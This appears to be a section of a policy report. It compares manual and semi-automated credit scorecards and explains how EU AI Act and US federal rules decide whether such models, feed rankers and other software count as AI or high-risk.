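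The last step turns the results into points. The researchers chose a scale on which 20 extra points double the odds of repaying, which are the probability of repaying divided by the probability of defaulting:

points = (20 / ln 2) × w × weight of evidence ≈ 28.9 × w × weight of evidence

The final lowest income bin has a weight of evidence of −0.334, so it gets 28.9 × 0.35 × (−0.334), or about −3 points. In the data used to build the scorecards, the overall odds of repaying were about 14 to 1. For a borrower at those odds, another 20 points would double them to 28 to 1 and cut the risk of default from about 1 in 15 to 1 in 29.

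Late payments matter much more than income. In the manual scorecard, a borrower gets 8 points for having no payments 30 to 59 days late in the past two years, and loses 29 for having two or more. That 37-point gap means the first borrower's odds of repaying are 2^(37/20), or about 3.6, times the second's, other things being equal.

### Two scorecards from the same records

Both scorecards use logistic regression for the final weights. For the semi-automated one, a decision tree chose the bin boundaries. At each step it picked the split that most reduced entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is:

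entropy = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the share of the group with each outcome. Entropy is zero when everyone in the group repaid and highest when half defaulted. Software then chose which facts to include by adding them one at a time.

For the manual scorecard, the researchers set the boundaries themselves. They also chose the facts, using a measure called information value:

information value = Σ (share of non-defaulters − share of defaulters) × weight of evidence

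The sum runs over a fact's bins. Income scored 0.072 with the starting bins, and the researchers kept facts that scored at least 0.02 with the final bins.

| | Semi-automated scorecard | Manual scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Bin boundaries | Decision tree | People |
| Choice of facts | Software | People, using information value |
| Final weights | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |
| Level of inference | 3a | 1 |
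| AUROC | 0.8517 | 0.8502 |
| Average precision | 0.3737 | 0.3602 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a scorecard rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing would score 0.5. To calculate average precision, one ranks the borrowers from riskiest to safest, finds the share of defaulters among the borrowers down to and including each defaulter, and averages those shares.

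Suppose a scorecard ranks ten borrowers from riskiest to safest, and the two who default are first and fourth. There are 16 ways to pair a defaulter with a non-defaulter, and the scorecard ranks the defaulter as riskier in 14 of them, so its AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. Defaulters make up 1 of the 1 borrowers ranked down to the first defaulter and 2 of the 4 ranked down to the second, so the average precision is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. When defaulters are rare, average precision is more informative about how well a scorecard picks them out. Only about 7% of the borrowers in the study defaulted, so random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.07.

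The difference in AUROC is tiny, equal to 15 more correct comparisons in every 10,000. Average precision differs by almost 4%, which might matter to a large lender. But the semi-automated method chose its facts by how much they improved average precision, so an advantage on that measure is unsurprising. The results also come from a single split of the data, so some of the gap could be chance.

The scorecards share five of their six facts, and the bins for all three types of late payment are identical. An invented applicant earns 4,000 a month, uses 20% of their credit limit, has a debt ratio of 0.3 and one mortgage, and has never paid late. The semi-automated scorecard gives them 31 points and the manual one 34, before adding a starting score. A three-point difference corresponds to a difference of about 11% in the odds of repaying. The applicant could not tell from the score which method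 the lender had used.

### How much human work takes a scorecard out?

Poretschkin and Naeven argue that regulators must examine the whole process of building a scorecard. Someone who saw only the final logistic regression would put both scorecards at Level 1 and miss the decision tree. The tree wouldn't be an AI system by itself, because it only divides facts into ranges, but it shapes the system that produces the score.

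They give the whole system the level of its highest-level component, a rule they say they introduced "tacitly". The rule is simple to apply, but they don't defend it against alternatives. A scorecard would also reach Level 3a if the lender used a decision tree to bin one minor variable and did everything else by hand, which seems too high.

Later human changes can lower the level again. The tree produced two neighbouring income bins that were both worth −3 points, and the researchers say merging them would leave the scorecard at Level 3a. If an expert replaced all the tree's boundaries, the tree would no longer count towards the level. A lender could exploit this by running the tree and then replacing its boundaries with nearby round numbers. A regulator would need honest development records to notice.

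The manual scorecard's low level is also debatable. The researchers moved its boundaries by hand to increase information value, which they calculated from the same records of who defaulted. This was a slower version of the tree's method. They also kept every fact above a fixed information value, which looks like using data to select from a list, or Level 2 in their framework.

The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is also unclear. In a footnote, the researchers consider a range from 0 to 100 that can be split only at whole numbers. A developer could list in advance all 99 ways to make one split, but there are more than 71 million ways to make five. The researchers would put the one-split case at Level 2, although the software does the same kind of work in both cases.

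The researchers acknowledge that lenders normally use larger data sets with more facts, but say this doesn't affect their analysis. That seems right for the levels, which depend on method. But the two scorecards may not perform so similarly with hundreds of facts to choose from, since software can try far more combinations than people can.

### Two readings of the guidelines

The Commission's guidelines mention logistic regression among the methods that can fall outside the definition of AI. If this exclusion covers any model based on regression, Level 1 falls outside the definition and the manual scorecard isn't AI. The semi-automated scorecard still is, because it uses a decision tree.

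Poretschkin and Naeven describe a second reading, on which fitting the weights already counts as deriving a model from data, so both scorecards would be AI. Like ICCL, they point out that the relevant paragraph is about improving or speeding up optimisation, which a credit model normally doesn't do.

The second reading fits the Act better, because the Act's recital on inference refers to deriving models from data and sets no minimum complexity. But lenders have relied on the first reading, and the Commission has not clearly rejected it.

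### The campaign over logistic regression

Lenders lobbied on this point before the Act was final. The European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) said that lenders mostly build credit scores with "traditional and straightforward statistical techniques", including logistic regression and decision trees. But decision trees, though traditional, reach Level 3a because they build their own structure from data.

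The Commission was also divided. *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 5 February 2025 that a dispute between departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidelines. The Commission approved the draft the next day. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, says that it and other financial groups helped move the Commission towards a narrower interpretation. Lobby groups have a reason to exaggerate their influence, but the guidelines did give lenders a new argument. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (Data Protection Report, 2025) said the exclusion could be "hugely impactful" because it might free many credit and insurance models from the Act's main duties.

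The clearest opposition came from ICCL, a civil liberties group rather than a consumer organisation.

The guidelines didn't settle the matter. In April 2026, the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* warned of signs that the EU's AI Office, which helps the Commission apply the Act, might extend the definition to common statistical methods. The paper, written for banks and insurers, accepts that regression can be part of an AI system when other components shape the decision. One of its tests is whether a method alters the "weighting, transformation or combination of variables" dynamically or on the basis of data.

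That test could work against the banks. The semi-automated scorecard might fail it, because the decision tree that sets the bin boundaries uses data to transform variables. Ordinary logistic regression would also fail if the test were read literally, since it uses data to set weights. The committee probably means changes made while a system is in use, but a neural network with fixed weights could then pass.

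Insurers have the same problem because they often use generalised linear models (GLMs), the family that includes linear and logistic regression. The German Association of Actuaries' *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026) argues that these models lack autonomy, adaptiveness and inference, which are all elements of the Act's definition. Experts choose the equation, the model doesn't change itself in use, and anyone can trace how it reached a result.

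The point about adaptiveness is weak because adaptiveness is optional in the Act's definition. It also wouldn't separate scorecards from more complex models in practice. None of the 13 banks in workshops held by banking supervisors let its AI models keep learning after release, according to *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025).

The claim that experts fully specify the model is doubtful too. In the actuaries' example, which predicts motor insurance claims, each extra year of age lowers the expected number of claims by about 2.5% (a factor of e^−0.025). Experts decided to include age in the equation, but the association lists −0.025 as an "estimate" and says a real insurer would have to estimate its own values from its customers' records.

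The association has a better argument, which is that insurers have less reason to choose a readable model if it brings the same legal duties as a neural network. This supports giving readable models lighter duties, but it doesn't show that they aren't AI.

### What supervisors have asked for

Financial supervisors have mostly sided with the industry, though their requests differ. Singh and colleagues, who work at the European Central Bank (ECB) and the German and Dutch central banks, wrote in November 2025 that there was "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression counts as AI under the Act.

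Four months later, the European Central Bank (2026) asked EU lawmakers to exclude GLMs used for credit scoring from the definition of high-risk AI systems. A scorecard could then still count as an AI system without being subject to the Act's main duties. The ECB argues that such models are easy to explain and that other rules already require banks to manage them. This solution is more straightforward than claiming that a model fitted to data doesn't infer anything, because it directly addresses the underlying disagreement about risk.

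The ECB would exempt these models only when they stand alone, not as part of a more complex AI system. It doesn't say whether using a decision tree for binning makes a scorecard part of such a system. If it does, the ECB's proposal would treat the two Fraunhofer scorecards differently, just as a narrow definition of AI would.

The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, made a similar request in April 2026 for models used in life and health insurance. According to the Actuarial Association of Europe's *The AAE supports EIOPA's call* (2026), EIOPA asked lawmakers to exempt GLMs under human supervision, along with generalised additive models, which let the effect of each fact follow a curve. MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026) reports that EIOPA also wanted a clearer definition of AI, and said insurers' linear models are not autonomous and have been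 in use since the 1980s. BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, wants a narrower and more pragmatic definition, according to the German Association of Actuaries.

Some of these arguments for leaving a method out rest on its decades of use, which comes close to the AI effect. But supervisors also cite transparency and existing oversight, and those reasons would apply equally to a readable model invented last year.

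The EU amended the Act in June 2026 but did not settle the question. ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, calls the unchanged definition a major source of uncertainty. On 10 July, EIOPA's *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026) again asked the Commission to exclude generalised linear models (GLMs) and generalised additive models (GAMs) from the definition. Four days later, *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) listed the European actuarial association's demands, which included confirmation that GLMs fall outside the definition. In April, the association had said that the Commission's guidelines already excluded them.

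The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) name credit scoring models for consumer loans and mortgages as high-risk, according to William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*. But the draft says that a system must first meet the Act's definition of AI, and it refers readers to the earlier guidelines to interpret that definition. A lender with a hand-built scorecard therefore still has no clear answer on whether the scorecard is an AI system. The duties for high-risk credit scoring begin to apply on 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

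## Which systems that count as AI does the EU Act regulate?

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to AI systems with certain uses. These uses include credit scoring but not ranking a social feed or filtering spam, so feed rankers and spam filters face almost no requirements even though they count as AI. Even a credit model may be exempt from the main duties if a lender started using it before December 2027.

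### What the Act requires

The Act bans a few practices. Since 2 December 2026, for example, it has banned offering software meant to create intimate images of real people without their consent. It also sets transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content. The heaviest duties fall on the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop these systems and sell them or use them under their own name. Among other things, providers must check the quality of the training data, document the system and make sure that people can oversee it.

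A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The European Commission calls this list exhaustive in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, so a system with an unlisted use is not high-risk under Annex III, however many people it affects.

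Every provider of an AI system, and every organisation that uses one at work, must help its staff to understand AI, so the Commission's earlier statement that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements is slightly too strong. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding. Complying should cost a spam filter company very little.

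### Which example systems are on the list?

| System | Counts as AI? | Use listed in Annex III? |
|---|---|---|
| Neural feed ranker | Yes | No |
| Recommender that targets political adverts | Yes | Yes |
| Logistic-regression scorecard for consumer loans | Unclear | Yes |
| Boosted-tree credit model for consumer loans | Yes | Yes |
| Trained detector of fraudulent loan applications | Yes | No, because of an exception |
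| Trained spam filter | Yes | No |
| Trained software that ranks job applicants | Yes | Yes |
| Benefits formula | No | Yes, but the list covers only AI systems |
| Trained model that assesses eligibility for benefits | Yes | Yes |

The entry on credit covers AI that evaluates a person's creditworthiness or sets their credit score. According to the European Commission, it applies to a credit bureau's model even when another company uses the score to make the decision. It doesn't apply to models that assess companies, or to models used only for services the Commission considers non-essential, such as premium credit cards and travel loans. A model that only sets interest rates is also outside the entry, even if it uses a credit score as an input. This is hard to reconcile with the entry's purpose, since a high enough interest rate can keep someone from borrowing as effectively as a refusal.

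Annex III makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The Commission says that the exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose, but that the lender may then use the output in its credit assessment. An applicant whom the software wrongly flags as a fraudster could be refused a loan, just as one with a low credit score could, but would not have the same protections.

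Recruitment software that ranks applicants is high-risk even when a recruiter can overrule the ranking, because, according to the Commission, human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. The Commission's other examples of high-risk systems include a website that ranks self-employed workers for customers, and software that chooses which social media users see a job advert. A social network could therefore use a high-risk system to place job adverts in a feed ranked by a system that isn't high-risk.

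Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A filter sold to screen out weak job applications is therefore high-risk. A general spam filter is not a recruitment tool, even if it occasionally hides an application from an employer and the applicant loses the chance of a job.

### The proposal to include social feeds

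In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add social media recommenders to Annex III. Parliament's text covered systems that recommend users' posts on "very large online platforms", which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Facebook, Instagram and X had received that designation two months earlier, so their feed rankers would have counted as high-risk.

The Council's version had no such entry, and the two sides left it out of the final Act. They negotiated in private, but the most likely reason is overlap with the Digital Services Act, the EU's platform law, which already required these companies to assess the risks of their recommenders. The 2026 amendment fits this explanation. In it, Parliament and the Council assigned the Commission to supervise AI systems built into very large platforms, and made the platform law's risk assessments the "first point of entry" for examining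 them. None of this suggests that lawmakers had stopped regarding feed rankers as AI.

Annex III covers AI intended to influence elections or how people vote. The European Commission gives as examples software that targets political adverts, "including specialised recommender systems", and software that matches voters with parties. It says a system's actual effect on voters doesn't matter. Software that targets political adverts is therefore high-risk even if it changes nobody's vote. X's feed ranker is high-risk only if X intends it to influence votes, even though Gauthier and colleagues found that it moved some users towards conservative views.

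Classifying systems by intended purpose is practical because a provider can do it before launch, when nobody knows the effects. It works less well for feeds, whose political effects researchers can measure only once people use them. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses without a full new law, but a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. Supporters of adding feeds would probably have to argue that feeds belong under "democratic processes".

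### The exemption for minor tasks

A system with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk label under Article 6(3), which exempts systems that don't materially influence decisions. The provider has to show that the system does at least one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a written decision.
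- It compares people's past decisions to find patterns or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that a benefits official will need.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. A system that labels documents "useful" or "less useful", or scores them, does more than a procedural task. A provider also can't split a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts and claim the exemption for each, because the Commission looks at how the parts work together.

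In a more generous example, the Commission would exempt software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, provided the official reviews the relevant information in the reports. An official with hundreds of cases may be tempted to read only the summary, and a summary that leaves out a symptom could change the decision.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. A credit model does this, so a lender can't avoid the high-risk duties by saying that its score is only preparation for a loan officer's decision. The exemption doesn't cover software that scores job applicants from their CVs either, because that is also profiling.

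A system can count as high-risk for profiling people other than those it was bought to assess. In another of the Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to spot recruitment decisions that depart from earlier ones. This could qualify for an exemption as a comparison of past decisions, but the system remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

Providers decide whether they qualify for the exemption. They must write down their reasoning before the system goes on sale or into use, and register the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this registration in 2025, but the European Parliament and Council kept a shorter version, calling registration "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability. A provider must still name the condition it relies on, but no longer has to enter a summary of its reasons or list the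 countries where the system is available.

Authorities can demand the full assessment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. But a journalist or campaign group looking at the database will see only that the provider considers a system's task "preparatory", for example, and not why. This makes it harder for outsiders to spot and report a doubtful claim.

### When the duties start

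The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition of AI, the first bans and the duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including credit scoring (originally 2 August 2026) |
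| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the high-risk duties start only if its design later changes significantly. The Act's bans apply regardless of when a system was introduced. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them, but there is no final deadline for those used by private companies.

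The amendment gave companies another 16 months to comply and also moved the cut-off for grandfathering. Under the original cut-off, a bank that introduced a credit model in October 2026 would have had to make it comply from the start, but now it may never have to.

The exemption can also cover copies sold later. According to recital 39 of the amendment, a provider that has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market can keep supplying others of the same "type and model" as long as the design stays the same. A software company could sell a scoring system to one bank in November 2027 and sell the same system to fifty others in the 2030s. The phrase "type and model" appears in the recital but not in Article 111(2), so a court could in principle read the exemption more narrowly.

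The dispute over whether logistic regression is AI therefore matters less. SCHUFA had introduced its new score by spring 2026. Even if a court ruled that the score came from an AI system, the high-risk duties would not apply until SCHUFA significantly changed the score's design. People who were refused a loan because of a grandfathered score probably could not use the Act's right to an explanation either, though other laws may give them one.

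### A credit model retrained in 2028

Suppose a bank builds its own boosted-tree credit model and starts using it on 1 October 2026. Because the bank built the model itself, the date that counts is the date of first use. That date is before 2 December 2027, so the model is grandfathered.

In March 2028 the bank retrains its credit-scoring model. The programmers keep the same method, inputs and settings, and only add the repayment records from 2026 and 2027. But because the data determine the structure of boosted trees, the new model may consist of several hundred different flowcharts. One applicant's estimated risk of default rises from 4.8% to 5.3%. The bank refuses anyone above 5%, so it now denies this person a loan, although nothing about them has changed.

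Whether the bank has changed the model's "design" depends on whether the word means the method for building the model, which is the same as before, or the finished set of flowcharts, which may have been almost entirely replaced. A logistic-regression scorecard is a little easier to judge, because retraining changes its weights but not the form of the equation.

According to recital 177 of the Act, a significant change means much the same as a "substantial modification". The Act defines that term as a change that the provider did not plan for in its "initial conformity assessment" and that affects whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, or one that alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act).

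This definition is hard to apply to older systems. A conformity assessment is the check a provider makes before launch to show that a system meets the high-risk requirements. The bank's model never had one, because the requirements did not yet apply. A regulator would have to guess what the bank would have planned for in 2026, then decide whether retraining affects compliance with rules the model may never have met.

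| What the bank does in March 2028 | Is it a significant change? |
|---|---|
| Retrains on newer records with the same method and inputs | Unclear, but probably not if it had always planned to |
| Adds customers' card transactions as a new input | Unclear, but more likely |
| Replaces the trees with a neural network | Very probably |
| Starts offering the score to landlords to choose tenants | Probably, because the purpose has changed |

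Retraining a system that has already been assessed can cause disputes about whether it needs a new assessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, its provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its results. Its accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists that it is still the same system. Many of the clinicians think it has become a different one and needs a new assessment.

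Ferrario proposes that a system stays the same if it has the same function, has the same commitments on matters such as accuracy, fairness and explanation, and meets those commitments to the same degree. Taken strictly, this would make a model a new system whenever it became more accurate, but the test allows for changes that the provider planned in its documents. That allowance would help the bank if it had written in 2026 that it would retrain the model every year and how far the results could move. But the test starts from the conformity assessment, which a grandfathered model doesn't have.

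### Are the delay and the exemption justified?

The case for delaying the duties is strong. Besides the late technical standards, the European Parliament and Council point to delays in setting up the national authorities that enforce the Act. The Commission's draft guidance was also due on 2 February 2026 but came out on 19 May, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). That left providers 75 days before the original deadline to work out whether their systems were high-risk, using guidance that could still change. Banks welcomed the extra time, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026).

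Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only bought time. If the duties are excessive, they will still be excessive for a lender launching a new model in 2028.

Grandfathering also has a reasonable purpose. Without it, every lender in the EU would have to bring its existing credit models up to the new requirements by the same day or stop using them, and borrowers could suffer if lenders withdrew models that worked. Product laws often exempt goods already on the market for similar reasons, since it would make little sense to require the owner of a ten-year-old machine to rebuild it each time the rules changed.

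Unlike a machine, software doesn't wear out and can be copied for as long as anyone wants it. But credit models become less accurate as borrowers and the economy change, which pushes lenders to retrain them. If retraining counts as a significant change, most grandfathered models will come under the Act within a few years; otherwise, some could stay outside it indefinitely.

Because any substantial change can bring an old credit model under the full set of duties, a lender has a reason to leave it alone, even if a new version would be more accurate or treat some group of applicants more fairly. The exemption for models launched before the cut-off also favours established companies. A firm that launches a credit model in January 2028 must pay for documentation, testing and oversight, while a competitor with a similar model from November 2027 need not. Providers who foresee this have an incentive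 to launch before the cut-off, even if their systems aren't ready.

A final deadline for private companies would remove most of these problems. Lawmakers evidently thought such a deadline was feasible, because they set one for systems intended for public authorities. It is reasonable to be stricter with the state because people can't take a benefits claim to a competing office, but borrowers lack a choice too, since they can't pick which credit bureau a bank consults.

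## How do US executive actions define AI?

Most US executive actions on AI use one of two definitions from Congress, and both cover software that learns from data. The rules for federal agencies are clearer than the EU's about simple models, because they count a logistic regression as AI however few weights it has. But they apply only to software that the agencies use, so a bank's scorecard can meet the definition without being subject to the rules.

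### Two definitions from Congress

The older definition is section 238(g) of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2019, one of the yearly laws that set US defence policy. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook of legal definitions of AI, describes it as the one that other laws most often adopt unchanged. According to section 238(g), artificial intelligence "includes":

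- a system that handles changing, unpredictable circumstances with little human oversight, or that learns from experience and gets better as it receives more data
- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action
- a system designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task
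- a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals by planning, reasoning and learning

A system needs to fit only one of these descriptions. The feed ranker, the spam filter and both credit models fit the first because they learn from data. The benefits formula is harder to place. It doesn't operate in unpredictable circumstances, but clerks once did the same calculation in their heads, so someone could argue that it performs a task requiring human-like cognition. The word "includes" also leaves the list open, so a system that fits none of the descriptions could still be AI.

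Congress passed the second definition as part of a law on AI research that took effect in January 2021. It appears in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) chapter as 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). Its first sentence closely follows the OECD's 2019 text and covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The second sentence adds that AI systems perceive environments, "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner", and use those models to suggest information or actions.

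NIST's definition lacks the statute's second sentence, so the benefits formula could literally be AI under it. The formula probably isn't AI under the statute, because nobody derived it through automated analysis. Fitting a scorecard to repayment records does look like automated analysis. A lender could object that looking up someone's records isn't "perceiving" an environment, but this objection is weak because the same chapter of the U.S. Code defines machine learning as an application of AI.

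### Which actions use which definition

| Action | Date | How it defines AI | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 | February 2019 | Federal investments in AI | |
| Executive Order 13960 | December 2020 | Section 238(g), as a "reference point" | |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Memo M-24-10 | March 2024 | Section 238(g), with notes | M-25-21 replaced it |
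| Executive Order 14179 | January 2025 | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | |
| Memo M-25-21 | April 2025 | Section 238(g), with the same notes | |
| Executive Order 14365 | December 2025 | No definition | |

Executive Order 13859, President Trump's first on AI, oddly defines AI as the full extent of federal investments in AI, including research, prototypes and data sets. That makes sense for an order about spending priorities, but no one can use it to decide whether a particular program is AI.

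The two memos come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out the president's policies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the newer definition and directed OMB to write rules for agencies, but OMB used the older definition in those rules. Friedler and Selbst (2025) point out in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that two earlier laws requiring such a memo also use section 238(g), which probably explains the choice. The mismatch recurred under President Trump, whose Executive Order 14179 refers to 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), as the copy in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* shows, while the memo that followed ten weeks later uses section 238(g). The difference hardly matters for routine systems because both definitions cover machine learning.

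Some recent actions concern only the newest kinds of AI. In a July 2025 order against "woke AI", the White House (2025) defined large language models rather than AI in general. None of the five example systems is a language model. X's feed ranker uses a network adapted from one, but it predicts likes and replies rather than text. According to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the president directed national security agencies in a June 2026 memo to work more closely with AI companies and to protect the most advanced models from foreign adversaries.

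Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, addresses state AI laws but doesn't define AI. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considers onerous. States with laws on that list risk losing some federal broadband money. The order cites as an example a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which was written to cover lending, among other decisions. Without a definition, officials could treat a state's rules on credit scoring software as AI rules in order to challenge them, even though no federal AI rule imposes requirements on the lenders who use that software.

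### AI inside common commercial products

Executive Order 13960 set out principles for agencies' use of AI and required them to publish lists of their AI uses. It exempted AI embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors and map navigation systems. According to LegisTrack's summary, the order also excluded defence and intelligence uses and some research.

This exemption comes closer to the AI effect than anything in the EU Act itself, because it depends on how common a product is. But the order only excused agencies from applying the principles to the software in a navigation app, without saying that the software isn't AI. Agencies still had to follow other laws when they used such products.

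In 2022, Congress put the exemption into the definition itself. The Advancing American AI Act defines an "artificial intelligence system" to include software that uses machine learning but not common commercial products with AI embedded in them. Under the Act, a word processor with embedded AI is therefore not an AI system.

Whether a spam filter counts as an AI system can therefore depend on how an agency buys it. An agency that buys its email service from Google or Microsoft gets a filter as part of a common commercial product, so the filter probably wouldn't count. If the agency bought the same filter separately from a security company, it probably would, even though the model and its mistakes would be identical.

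Neither the order nor the Act specifies how common a product must be to qualify for the exemption, which reasonably spares agencies from reporting on every spellchecker. Thousands of employers may use the same personnel software, and some of it ranks job applicants. A vendor could argue that this software is also a common commercial product, although the examples of word processors and maps suggest that Congress had more harmless software in mind.

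The exemption has a limited effect on the current rules. Memo M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), repeats the Act's definition of an AI system, but it defines its own scope using the term "AI", which has no such exemption. The memo applies to any part of a larger product that relies on AI, so it seems to cover the filter in a commercial email service but not the calendar in the same service.

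### No system is too simple

In its 2024 memo M-24-10, which it called *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, OMB included four notes on how to interpret the definition of AI in section 238(g). Under the first, the definition covers all kinds of machine learning. Under the fourth, a system can be AI with or without autonomy or human oversight. The second and third notes matter more for routine systems.

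One note excludes software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", along with software that learns only by copying an observed practice exactly. The benefits formula is therefore not AI. The other note says that "no system should be considered too simple to qualify", regardless of factors such as the number of parameters, the type of model or the amount of training data.

The Trump administration kept all four notes when it replaced the 2024 memo in 2025. Friedler and Selbst write that the note on simplicity ensures that the definition covers linear and logistic regression. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo while working at the White House, so their reading is good evidence of what its drafters wanted.

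Under the rule, the Department of Veterans Affairs lists its Care Assessment Needs score as a use of AI. Friedler and Selbst quote the department describing the score as a set of logistic regression models that sort patients by risk. European banks have argued for years that logistic regression isn't AI.

| Software | European Commission's guidelines | OMB's memos |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression that scores people | Unclear | AI |
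| Forecast that uses last week's average temperature | Not AI | AI if read literally |
| Expert system for medical diagnosis, with rules people wrote | AI | Not AI |
| Benefits formula | Not AI | Not AI |

The US rule is easier to apply because an official mostly has to ask whether data determined any part of the software's behavior. It is also so broad that a spreadsheet could count as AI if it uses an average to make a forecast, since an average is a number learned from data. The European Commission excluded such forecasts to avoid that result. But the breadth does little harm in the US, because an agency has to do almost nothing for a harmless system except list it.

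Expert systems are the one case in the table where the American rule is narrower. If a federal hospital used a program with hundreds of hand-written rules to diagnose patients, the program would not count as AI under the memo, although it might under section 238(g) alone.

The Commission was also interpreting a law that binds banks and insurers, who lobbied for a narrower reading. Lenders had much less reason to object to an American memo that treats regression as AI, because the memo doesn't regulate them.

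### What makes a system "high-impact"

Under M-25-21, the main duties apply only to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, privacy, health, and access to credit, housing, jobs and government services.

An agency must test a high-impact system and assess its likely effects before using it. It then has to monitor the system, train the staff who use it, make sure people oversee it, and offer human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. It must also let users and the public give feedback where appropriate. The 2024 memo also required agencies to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them and to let them opt out where practicable, but neither requirement is on the 2025 list.

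OMB applied the rules to existing systems as well as new ones. Agencies had until April 2026 to bring each system into compliance or stop using it. An agency with a twenty-year-old scorecard therefore had one year to meet the requirements, whereas a European bank's credit model can stay outside the EU Act's high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly.

Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the duties, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The officer must review each waiver every year.

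The memo also lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include deciding applications for federal loans and benefits, screening candidates for federal jobs, detecting benefit fraud and limiting the reach of protected speech. An agency can overcome the presumption by explaining in writing why a system doesn't meet the definition.

Both memos use the phrase "principal basis" in their definitions, but only the 2025 memo also uses it in the list of presumed uses. The 2024 OMB list named credit scoring and covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Suppose a federal loan officer looks at a learned credit score, three years of tax returns and a business plan. The score surely has a significant influence on the decision, but the officer could say that the business plan was the principal basis. The wording is "a principal basis", not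 "the principal basis", so a decision can have more than one. This supports the applicant's case that the score was also a principal basis, but doesn't settle it.

### Ranking applicants for federal jobs

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies on how to apply this test. Its memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), says that an AI output generally isn't a principal basis if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. OPM's chief information officer said the memo was meant to help "overly cautious" agencies, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026).

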